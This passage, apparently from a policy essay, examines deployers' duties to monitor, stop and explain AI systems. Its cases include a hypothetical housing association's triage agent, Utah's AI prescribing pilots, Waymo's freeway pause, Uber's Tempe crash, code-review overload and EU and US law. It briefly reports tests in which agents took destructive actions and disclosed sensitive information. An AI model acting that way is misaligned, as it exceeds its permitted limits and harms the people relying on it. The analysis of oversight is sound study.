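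Doubling the sample to 4% reduces the total to about 35, while stopping the agent instantly instead of after two days prevents only four closures. A faster shutdown therefore makes little difference when the overseer samples so little. If she read everything, she would find the problem after only 1.25 harmful closures on average, and the delay in stopping the agent would cause most of the harm.

When faults are rarer, just as many harmful closures get through on average before the overseer recognises one, because *h* does not appear in the first term. If the agent made one harmful closure a week, an average of 62.5 would still get through first, though this would take more than a year.

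The formula assumes that the overseer samples at random and reads promptly, that harmful closures occur at a steady rate, and that one recognised case is enough to make the association act. It also assumes that nobody else raises the alarm and that she is equally likely to recognise every harmful closure. These last two assumptions are the least realistic, and they bias the result in opposite directions. Tenants without heating complain, so the association would probably hear of many faults sooner than the formula predicts (though a tenant with carbon monoxide poisoning may mistake it for flu). But if the overseer always recognises eight kinds of dangerous message and never recognises two others, *d* may average 0.8, and she will still miss those two however much she reads.

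An alternative is a rule that holds every message mentioning gas or boilers until a person has checked it, which Baum and colleagues would call an escalation trigger. If nine in ten of the harmful closures involve such a message, and the reader again recognises the danger four times in five, the rule prevents 72% of harmful closures. In the 33 days or so that the sampling arrangement needs to find the fault and stop the agent, about 19 would get through instead of 66. If the first affected tenant's message mentions the boiler, the chance that somebody notices the danger is 80% under the rule, compared with 1.6% under sampling.

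The rule means more work: if 40 of the 400 daily closures involve these words, somebody has to read 40 messages instead of 8. A held report is also no safer than a closed one if nobody reads it over the weekend, so the association would need a default, such as sending an engineer when a message has waited four hours. The rule would also miss a message like "heating playing up again", which contains neither word. The association would therefore still have to sample the messages that the rule lets through, or it might not find out what the word list leaves out until somebody was hurt.

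### A show of control

Anticipatory oversight produces written agendas, inspection records and revision histories. Baum and colleagues themselves raise the objection that these documents can make it look as if people control a system when they don't. They cite Faas and colleagues on how putting a human in the loop can legitimise decisions that person did not really control. An association could write a careful agenda, hold an inspection every month and sign the form each time without ever changing what the agent does.

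They reply that the framework makes the illusion identifiable when it occurs but does not prevent it. Their account suggests a practical test, because they require the agent's behaviour to change when the agenda changes. The association could delete the line about tenants who understate problems, run last month's messages through a copy of the agent, and see whether it closes any more reports. If the results are identical, the line probably had no effect. The tenant can't run this test, but she can ask what the last six inspections changed. "Nothing" is an acceptable answer only if the association can show that its inspectors would have noticed a problem, for instance because they found planted test messages.

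### When the duty is not to deploy

Baum and colleagues treat deciding whether to use a system at all as part of overseeing it. They set three conditions for a high-risk agent to meet before deployment. The deployer must be able to express its reasons in the agenda without reducing them to a rigid list of rules, people must be able to compare what the agent did with the agenda, and revisions must take effect reliably and soon enough to matter.

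They add that existing agents do not seem to meet these conditions except in trivial ways, and cite live tests in which Shapira and colleagues found eleven kinds of failure, including destructive actions on the underlying computer system and the disclosure of sensitive information. The tests are good evidence that such failures happen, but weaker evidence about an agent with very few options, because testers who look for failures don't measure how often a confined system produces them. An agent that can book engineers but can't close a report might easily satisfy all three conditions.

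The argument also leaves out what happens if nobody deploys the agent. If the association's clerks were losing one report in twenty, delaying the agent would leave tenants with the clerks' mistakes, and an imperfectly overseen agent might be safer. But the association can't claim that the agent does better than the clerks unless it knows how often the agent goes wrong, and it can't know that without seeing what the agent closes. So at least the condition about reading what the agent did still holds.

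### Utah's prescribing pilot

A deployer can start a system under close review and relax the review as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised its AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne. Nolla Health supplies the system and runs the service, so it is both provider and deployer. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the year-long pilot covers only adults and topical treatments, excludes severe acne, and lets the system choose only from treatment pathways that people have approved beforehand.

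ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company on the three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. From then until the 500th patient, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, physicians review a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system has escalated. ASCO AI in Oncology instead describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. A wrong prescription in the second stage could therefore stand for up to a week on the company's account, but only up to a day on ASCO's.

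The largest change comes after the first 100 patients, when the physicians start finding errors afterwards instead of preventing them. The sampling formula gives a rough estimate of how many faulty prescriptions get through at the next step. If a physician recognises four in five, a 10% sample lets through an average of 12.5, up to and including the first one she recognises. The extra review of side effects should catch many faults sooner, but it won't help much with a treatment that does nothing, since the patient may just give up on it.

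To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval. Seeing no serious events in 500 patients rules out only fairly common harm. If six in every thousand patients suffered such an event, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. Serious events should be much rarer than that with mild acne treatments anyway, so acne is a sensible place to start, but their absence proves little about the system. According to an official page of the Utah Department of Commerce, another company, Legion, whose system renews prescriptions, must meet stricter terms. It needs more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests, which physicians review in advance, and more than 99% over the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Mistakes by Legion's system could be far worse than in acne treatment, because it must hand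 patients over to a clinician when they show signs such as suicidality or mania.

Staged review did not reassure Utah's Medical Board, which wrote that Doctronic, an earlier system for renewing prescriptions, would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight. The state's AI office replied, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), partly by pointing out that a physician was approving every renewal in the first phase, which answers the objection only for that phase.

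Nolla cannot pass its monitoring duty to the state. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to have an effective plan to monitor and minimise risks, makes it "fully responsible" for monitoring, and bars it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the system's outputs. The agreement adds that the state is not endorsing the technology. Still, because the state approves each loosening in writing, it can reasonably be asked to explain why it did so.

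### Waymo's freeway pause

Nolla announced conditions for moving forward with deployment. A deployer must also be able to pull back, as Waymo did in November 2026. Waymo develops driverless cars and runs a taxi service with them, so it too is both provider and deployer. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Three of the cars had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026), and another had tried to pass a highway patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026).

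The order applied only to California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere it offered them. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County. Waymo's decision seems right, because a fault that appears near San Francisco is evidence about every car that runs the same software. By the same reasoning, if the association found a wrongly closed boiler report in one building, it should suspend such closures in every building.

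Waymo's actions earlier in the year are more open to question. Similar incidents occurred on May 18. Waymo intervened that month, but Technopolis News reports that the pattern persisted despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps. A deployer's claim to have fixed a problem is adequate only if the deployer can also explain how it knew the fix had worked before it let the system resume. The DMV now requires this of Waymo, and its restriction will stay in place until the company shows that its corrective action is effective.

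Waymo kept its cars running on city streets. A partial stop like this can be the best response, and the association could likewise suspend closures while the agent kept booking engineers. But the deployer then has to explain why it believes the fault is confined to the part it switched off. Waymo, for example, would have to explain why the fault wouldn't also affect its cars in construction zones on city streets.

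## Whether people can do the monitoring asked of them

People who monitor a system get bored, fall behind, and come to trust it if it is usually right. The housing association's overseer has so far been unrealistically dependable, because she recognises four in five of the harmful closures she reads and that rate is the same on her two-hundredth morning as on her first.

This affects what anyone can demand of a deployer. Under the principle philosophers call "ought implies can", a person has a duty to do something only if she is able to do it. If nobody could have spotted the boiler reports among hundreds of closures, the overseer seems to have had no duty to spot them. The association might then argue that it had no duty either, since an organisation can watch only through its people.

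Whether people can do the monitoring depends largely on how the work is arranged. One employee with another job probably can't read 400 messages a day, but two employees with no other work could. So evidence that people fail at monitoring means little without a description of the arrangement they worked under.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective at reducing risk:

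- *Causal power*: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only a "pseudo-option".
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about her situation, including what the risk is and what would avert it.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on any available course of action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Their example is supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles.
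- *Fitting intentions*: she actually wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software might use the position to make its decisions worse.

All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the context. Sterz and colleagues also hold that the first three together make a person morally responsible, so a job dull enough to make an overseer ineffective also relieves her of responsibility for what she misses.

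They allow that a deployer who meets the same three conditions is also responsible. But their definition requires the deployer to *have* sufficient knowledge, so a company could escape responsibility by never checking on its overseers. Answerability avoids this result because people can still ask the company why it didn't check.

These conditions help to explain automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output instead of looking for information oneself. According to Sterz and colleagues, this bias is especially likely when a system is reliable, because it is then rational for the person monitoring it to focus on something else. If nothing goes wrong for a while, the habit can become what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

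Some countermeasures have helped. Training that exposes people to a system's errors can make them better at catching errors later. Making people think about a case themselves before they decide partly counteracts the influence of the system's answer, though they like the system less. In some classification tasks, people working with software did better when they had to choose from a short list of answers it offered. Sterz and colleagues describe the overall evidence as mixed and warn that an overseer who must file a report whenever she overrides the system may stop overriding it. If the association asks its overseer to justify every closure she reverses but none that she lets stand, it encourages her to let them stand.

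Later work connects the four conditions to how overseers experience their jobs. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, links self-control to stimulating work and autonomy, and causal power to a feeling that one's contribution is meaningful. The second link is doubtful, since an overseer who doesn't know her stop button is broken might still find her work very meaningful. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. This finding concerns how responsible people *feel*, but it suggests that an overseer whose deployer gives her no real options may also think the outcome has little to do with her.

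### More work than reviewers can read

Software companies record who approved each change, so their records are unusually good evidence of what happens when machines produce more than people can check. A programmer who wants to change a shared codebase submits a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before the change takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

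The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work, and the total number had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of human reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment in a human review fell from about 39% to 21%.

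The percentages understate the increase because the total number of changes also grew. If 11% of changes went without human review before, and 32% of 3.1 times as many did afterwards, the number without human review rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. People seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, so the extra work was approved without comment or not reviewed by a human at all.

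A reviewer may approve a change without comment after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong. The share of changes that the company later had to reverse also stayed flat, so the AI reviewers may have worked well enough. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that many defects and incidents don't lead to reversals. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI. And the comparison is more about volume than about trust in machines, since for the same author in the same month, AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review than other changes of similar size.

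*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. For people who run fleets of coding agents, the rate dropped below 30%. Their rate was already about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so the agents do not account for the entire difference.

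One remedy is to have AI help the reviewers. In the survey and interviews of *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, but those who did still seemed to have difficulty with the volume. Using AI also created work, since 89% checked whether its comments were valid. Only 13% used AI to decide which pull requests most needed their attention. That seems like a missed opportunity, because this use would do the most to direct scarce reading time to the dangerous cases.

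### The death in Tempe

Overseers can also fail when almost nothing happens. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had developed the self-driving system and was running it, so it was both provider and deployer. The overseer was the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who sat alone behind the wheel.

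The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. Safety drivers had to monitor the road and the system, keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, note unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency. Vasquez, the safety driver in the collision, had completed three weeks of training and had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode.

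The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it never predicted her path, partly because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for another second because Uber wanted to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. The alert then came about 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

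Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the impact. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console. According to streaming service records, her phone was playing a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, enough to prevent the crash.

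*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. Nobody could have responded to the alert in time. But Vasquez's job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert, and an attentive person could have watched it for those few seconds.

Uber had made several decisions that left a great deal depending on her:

- Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people. Uber then gave both jobs to one, after installing a tablet that made note-taking easier, and told investigators that this allowed it to run more cars.
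- Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. The checks that Uber did make between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule.
- The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had equipped it with automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its own system was driving because the two systems' radars might interfere. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, this braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the rest.
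- Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The NTSB's findings of probable cause explain how an accident happened and do not assign fault or blame.

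The Maricopa County Attorney's Office, whose county includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so the attorney's office in neighbouring Yavapai County took over the decision about charges (Yavapai County Attorney's Office, 2019). That office found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (WLRN, 2019). Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019). In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, 2023).

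The driver's lawyers said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone. They also argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving her without a second employee: "It was not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. But the NTSB listed other tasks for the driver, including noting events on the tablet, which meant looking away from the road.

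### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed and ran it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside during a crash. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) uses the similar term "liability sink" for an operator who takes the blame for outputs that she was not responsible for creating and may not sufficiently understand.

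The punishment after the Tempe crash fits the description well. Prosecutors charged only the person with the least say over how many people sat in the car, whether its emergency braking worked and whether anyone checked the footage. That did not protect Uber completely, though. The company had to explain itself to federal investigators, Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state, and the NTSB publicly criticised its safety culture.

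The idea of a moral crumple zone fits the case much less well on control. Vasquez had a working brake and a clear view, and the NTSB's evidence suggests she was distracted by a television show that she chose to play. The idea would fit better if she had been staring at the road in a daze after months of uneventful loops. It also fits better if her lawyers are right that messages from her employer distracted her.

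Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, rejects this division. He thinks the NTSB correctly recognised that routine trips make a loss of vigilance inevitable, then inexplicably named Vasquez as the probable cause. In his view, talk of "automation complacency" places the fault in the human's mind. The NTSB did call her prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency, and it concluded from decades of research that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Among the findings it cites is that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. The studies date from 1982 to 2010 and cover settings such as air traffic control and simulated industrial plants, so they may not apply exactly to someone reading tenants' messages.

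This finding means the association could detect harmful closures later than the earlier estimate for a 2% sample suggested. That estimate assumed that the overseer recognises 80% of the harmful closures she reads, however rare they are. If rarity halved her rate to 40%, an average of 125 harmful closures would occur up to and including the first one she recognised, instead of 62.5.

Green and the prosecutor can both be right, because a person can be able to pay attention at any given moment without being able to do so at every moment. If each safety driver watches the road 95% of the time, and a fleet meets 100 situations a year in which only the driver can prevent a crash, the chance that the driver is watching in all 100 is about 0.6%. A driver who wasn't watching failed to do something she could have done, but a company that relies on its drivers to be watching every time is relying on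 something that almost certainly won't happen.

### Whether the duty lapses

One conclusion from this evidence is that deployers have no duty to monitor a system that people can't monitor. Deployers have only human overseers to do the monitoring, and nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. It would also be unfair to demand that an organisation justify its failure to do it. Another argument is that dropping the duty would be more honest. Sterz and colleagues note the criticism that human oversight may merely legitimise imperfect systems. If everybody admitted that nobody can watch an agent that takes thousands of steps a day, deployers could no longer reassure the public by pointing to the employee who supposedly does.

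The argument works for the overseer, at least for lapses that no normal person could avoid. It is weaker when extended to the deployer, because the overseer can only watch more closely, while the deployer can hire a second person, limit what the system does, slow it down or switch it off.

The duty is therefore better stated as a choice among three options. The deployer must ensure that people monitor the system adequately, restrict the system until the monitoring they can manage is adequate, or not run it. If adequate monitoring is impossible, the deployer can still restrict the system or not run it, and neither requires anyone to stay alert for hours. On this second conclusion, the duty shifts to the people who choose the staffing, the design and whether to deploy at all. This is consistent with the principle that ought implies can, because these people can do what the duty requires.

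A deployer that can't monitor a system may still have to answer for an earlier choice that made monitoring impossible. A driver who has fallen asleep can't steer, but she has to answer for continuing to drive when she felt herself nodding off. Similarly, the association made monitoring impossible when it assigned one busy employee to 400 closures a day, just as it would have by buying software that keeps no usable records.

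Uber's behaviour after the crash supports this view. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, limited speeds to 25 mph, and installed cameras that alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Solving the radar problem took engineering work, but Uber had previously put two people in each car and already had footage its supervisors could have watched. More training alone would probably have done little, since the NTSB found that neither Vasquez's experience nor her knowledge of the system was a factor.

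The anticipatory oversight that Baum and colleagues describe shifts the work in the same direction. They cite a consensus paper from a 2025 seminar on human oversight, which accepts that real-time oversight of highly autonomous systems "may be infeasible" and treats guardrails set before deployment as a research frontier. Ben Green, an algorithms and public policy scholar whose work Sterz and colleagues discuss, wants no one to rely on people to oversee a system until there is evidence that they can. The association could get such evidence by planting test messages for a month.

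Moving the duty is difficult because a deployer may not know that its overseers are failing. This is a poor excuse for Uber, which had the cameras and had already caught 18 drivers, but a better one for a small landlord whose supplier said that one person could easily keep up. The duty may also have to move further than the overseer's manager. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the target counted completed pull requests and ignored the quality of review, so a team leader who insisted on careful reading would have fallen behind on that target. The officer who set it is the natural person to ask about this. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for review alongside targets for output and deciding in advance which changes may go through without a human.

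A duty can extend to a second party without releasing the first. Vasquez can be held responsible for using her phone when she should have been monitoring the car, and Uber for having her monitor it alone.

The duty to stop an agent sometimes lapses, though usually not for long. Suppose the association's agent goes wrong at midnight, its off switch fails, and the software company doesn't answer the phone. The association can't stop the agent until someone at the company answers, so until then it has no duty to. It can still warn the tenants, so it must, and in the morning it must explain why it had never tested the switch.

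## What the law requires deployers to watch, stop and explain

The law makes some of these duties binding, but mostly for uses other than a landlord's repairs desk. The EU AI Act places its main duties on deployers of *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as hiring, credit scoring or ranking emergency calls, or because it is built into a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device. An agent that sorts tenants' messages is probably not high-risk under the Act, even though its mistakes can lead to someone being poisoned. The duties are easier to follow in a second invented case, in which a private ambulance company uses an AI system to rank emergency calls and merge calls it classifies as duplicates.

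The rules would still apply to the company if a dispatcher confirmed each ranking. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) says that under the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, a system stays high-risk however much people take part in its decisions. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that this is because human involvement does not change the system's purpose.

### Dates and guidance

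The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect a few days earlier and postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The law firm Cooley explains that the technical standards needed to show compliance were not ready.

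According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an Annex III system that was on the market before the December 2027 date comes under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act doesn't treat changes that the provider planned for when it first assessed the system as substantial modifications, so regular updates may not trigger the requirements.

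The Commission planned to issue guidelines on the obligations of deployers of high-risk systems during 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. At the end of July, Mayer Brown (2026) listed draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, along with published ones on general-purpose AI and on transparency. The transparency guidelines cover duties such as labelling deepfakes, which have applied since August 2026 and have little to do with monitoring systems.

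### Article 26, duty by duty

Article 26 first requires deployers to follow the *instructions for use*, in which the provider explains what the system is for and how to use it properly. The ambulance company must take technical and organisational measures to ensure it follows them, so emailing the document to dispatchers would hardly be enough.

The company must also give its overseers "the necessary support", as well as choosing people with the competence, training and authority for the job. Article 14 deals with the same people from the provider's side. As set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it requires providers to supply a system in a form that enables overseers to:

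- understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it, and detect anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system;
- bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Neither article is much use without the other, because an overseer needs both a stop button and permission to press it. The automation bias requirement is modest, because being aware of a bias does not always remove it.

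The company must then monitor the system's operation. The Act requires providers to build in automatic logging that supports this, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 specifies how many rankings someone must read, or how soon.

The duty to step in is more definite. If the company has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may create an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use. It must also inform the provider or distributor, and the national authority that enforces the Act, without undue delay. These duties apply even without proof or an injury. They seem to depend on the evidence the company has rather than what it concluded from that evidence, so a manager with three complaints about wrongly merged calls could not plead that the danger never occurred to him. A company that monitored nothing might have no reason to suspect a risk,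 but it would already have broken the monitoring duty. Suspension also assumes that the dispatchers can still rank calls without the system.

The company has a separate duty to report a *serious incident*. The term covers a malfunction that leads "directly or indirectly" to a death or serious harm to health, which would include one that led to a patient's death because dispatchers never saw the second call. The company must inform the provider immediately, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it must follow the reporting rules for providers in Article 73, which set a limit of ten days after a death and fifteen days in most other cases.

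Deployers must keep the system logs they control for at least six months. A provider that hosts the system may hold the logs instead, for the same minimum period. Six months is short for a rule meant to let people reconstruct what happened. If a family first hears about the merged call at an inquest a year later, both companies may have lawfully deleted the logs.

Under Article 27, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess how most Annex III systems would affect fundamental rights before first using them. The assessment describes how people will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if the risks it identifies occur, including how it will handle complaints. After a death, the family's lawyer could compare what the ambulance company did with what it had told the authority it would do.

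### How the duty depends on the provider

Article 26 requires monitoring "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the provider largely determines what the deployer has to look at. If the instructions require the ambulance company to check a hundred merged calls a week, an inspector can ask to see those checks. If the instructions are only to "monitor performance regularly", the deployer's duty is almost as vague.

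Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to state the system's expected accuracy, the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it may become dangerous, the measures for human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. A provider that omits any of this breaches its own duty, but the deployer may not discover the omission until after a patient has died.

Providers may also ask too much of deployers. To protect itself, a provider could write in its instructions that a qualified dispatcher must recheck every ranking within ten seconds. If nobody can do that, a company that buys the system anyway will break Article 26 as soon as it starts using it. The company cannot reasonably blame human limitations, since it could have read the instructions before signing.

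Following the instructions is not a complete defence for the deployer either. A deployer must suspend the system when using it as instructed looks dangerous, and Article 26 leaves the deployer's other legal duties in place. An ambulance company that checked its hundred calls, found five bad merges and carried on would have broken the law even though it followed the instructions.

A deployer of a general-purpose agent may have no other provider to depend on, because under Article 25 a deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. Data Protection Report gives the example of creating an agent to sift CVs. An employer that does this with an off-the-shelf agent has to work out the risks and write the instructions itself. The original provider must help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system must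 not be turned into a high-risk one. Cautious providers have a reason to specify this, which would leave the employer responsible for monitoring a system it doesn't understand very well.

### Rights to an explanation

Article 26 mostly makes deployers answer to authorities and providers, while Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision a right to an explanation from the deployer. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on an Annex III system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

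EU data protection law already provides something similar for decisions based *solely* on automated processing. People subject to such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. She wanted to know how the agency reached this result, but it invoked trade secrecy.

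The Court held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency believed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the authority or court, which would weigh her interests against the agency's. National law could not replace that weighing with a general rule excluding access to trade secrets.

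The ruling supports the distinction between answering for a system and explaining its code. But an explanation of how different data would have changed the customer's score doesn't cover why the agency considers its method fair, or why the phone company relied on it for a €10 contract. The Court linked the explanation to her right to contest the decision, and she might get those reasons by contesting it.

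If the association is in the EU, data protection law may cover the boiler case even though the AI Act's high-risk rules probably do not. Nobody at the association read the tenant's messages before the agent closed her reports, so the closures look like fully automated decisions. She would have to show that they affected her about as significantly as a legal decision would. That is not easy for most repair reports, but it should be easier for one about a boiler giving off carbon monoxide.

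Article 86 goes further in one respect, because it also covers decisions that a human makes based on a system's output. Otherwise a deployer could avoid having to explain a decision by having an employee click "approve".

### Explanations without monitoring in the United States

US federal law imposes no general duties on deployers of AI, though it has rules for particular industries. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after President Trump warned them not to. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal to bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. State laws about how businesses *use* AI might survive such a bar.

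Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 that would have required deployers to run risk-management programmes and carry out impact assessments, but it never took effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with the narrower *Senate Bill 26-189*, which covers technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, insurance and home leases.

A landlord in Denver who uses software to score applicants must tell them so, at least by a prominent public notice. If the landlord rejects an applicant after the software gives her a low score, it must describe in plain language, within 30 days, the decision and the part the software played in it. She can then ask how to correct wrong data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", have a person reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the training to do this and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the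 available primary evidence, and may not simply default to the software's output. The landlord must keep compliance records for three years, six times the EU minimum for logs.

The new act contains no general duty to monitor. Developers must give deployers instructions for monitoring, but no provision requires deployers to follow them. A Colorado landlord could leave its screening software unmonitored all year and still comply, provided it explained each rejection properly. The duty to explain protects rejected applicants, who know that something has gone wrong, but does much less for people who don't know, such as a tenant whose boiler report has vanished. Such reports would probably fall outside the act anyway, because it excludes routine processes such as "customer service triage" that do not materially influence access to a covered service.

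The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay it. Only the state's attorney general can enforce its disclosure and review duties. Until 2030, unless a business broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, the attorney general must usually give it 60 days to fix any fixable violation before taking enforcement action. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding. The objection is fair, and applicants have as much reason as businesses to want to know which violations the state will pursue.

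California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but differ on human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only where technology makes a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A Californian business can therefore exempt its system by employing a reviewer who meets these conditions, but an EU deployer cannot gain an exemption this way. This gives Californian businesses a reason to hire reviewers, but also to exaggerate how much those reviewers do. California's rules also exempt many smaller companies, whereas Colorado's act applies to organisations of any size, including non-profits.

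Under another Californian law, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*). According to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the aim is to ensure accountability when AI causes harm. Deployers can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so the law does not make them liable for everything their systems do. Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap rests largely on what people could foresee, so a deployer could still use much of it in a Californian court, but could not present the machine's independence as a defence in itself.

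Colorado has a similar rule for consequential decisions. Using automated technology "does not excuse, justify, or provide a defense" to liability under other laws. A deployer therefore cannot offer its use of the technology as either of the replies Duff distinguishes, a justification or an excuse. A landlord accused of discrimination can still defend its decision, but only with reasons that would have been valid if an employee had made it.

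### Named monitors for driverless cars

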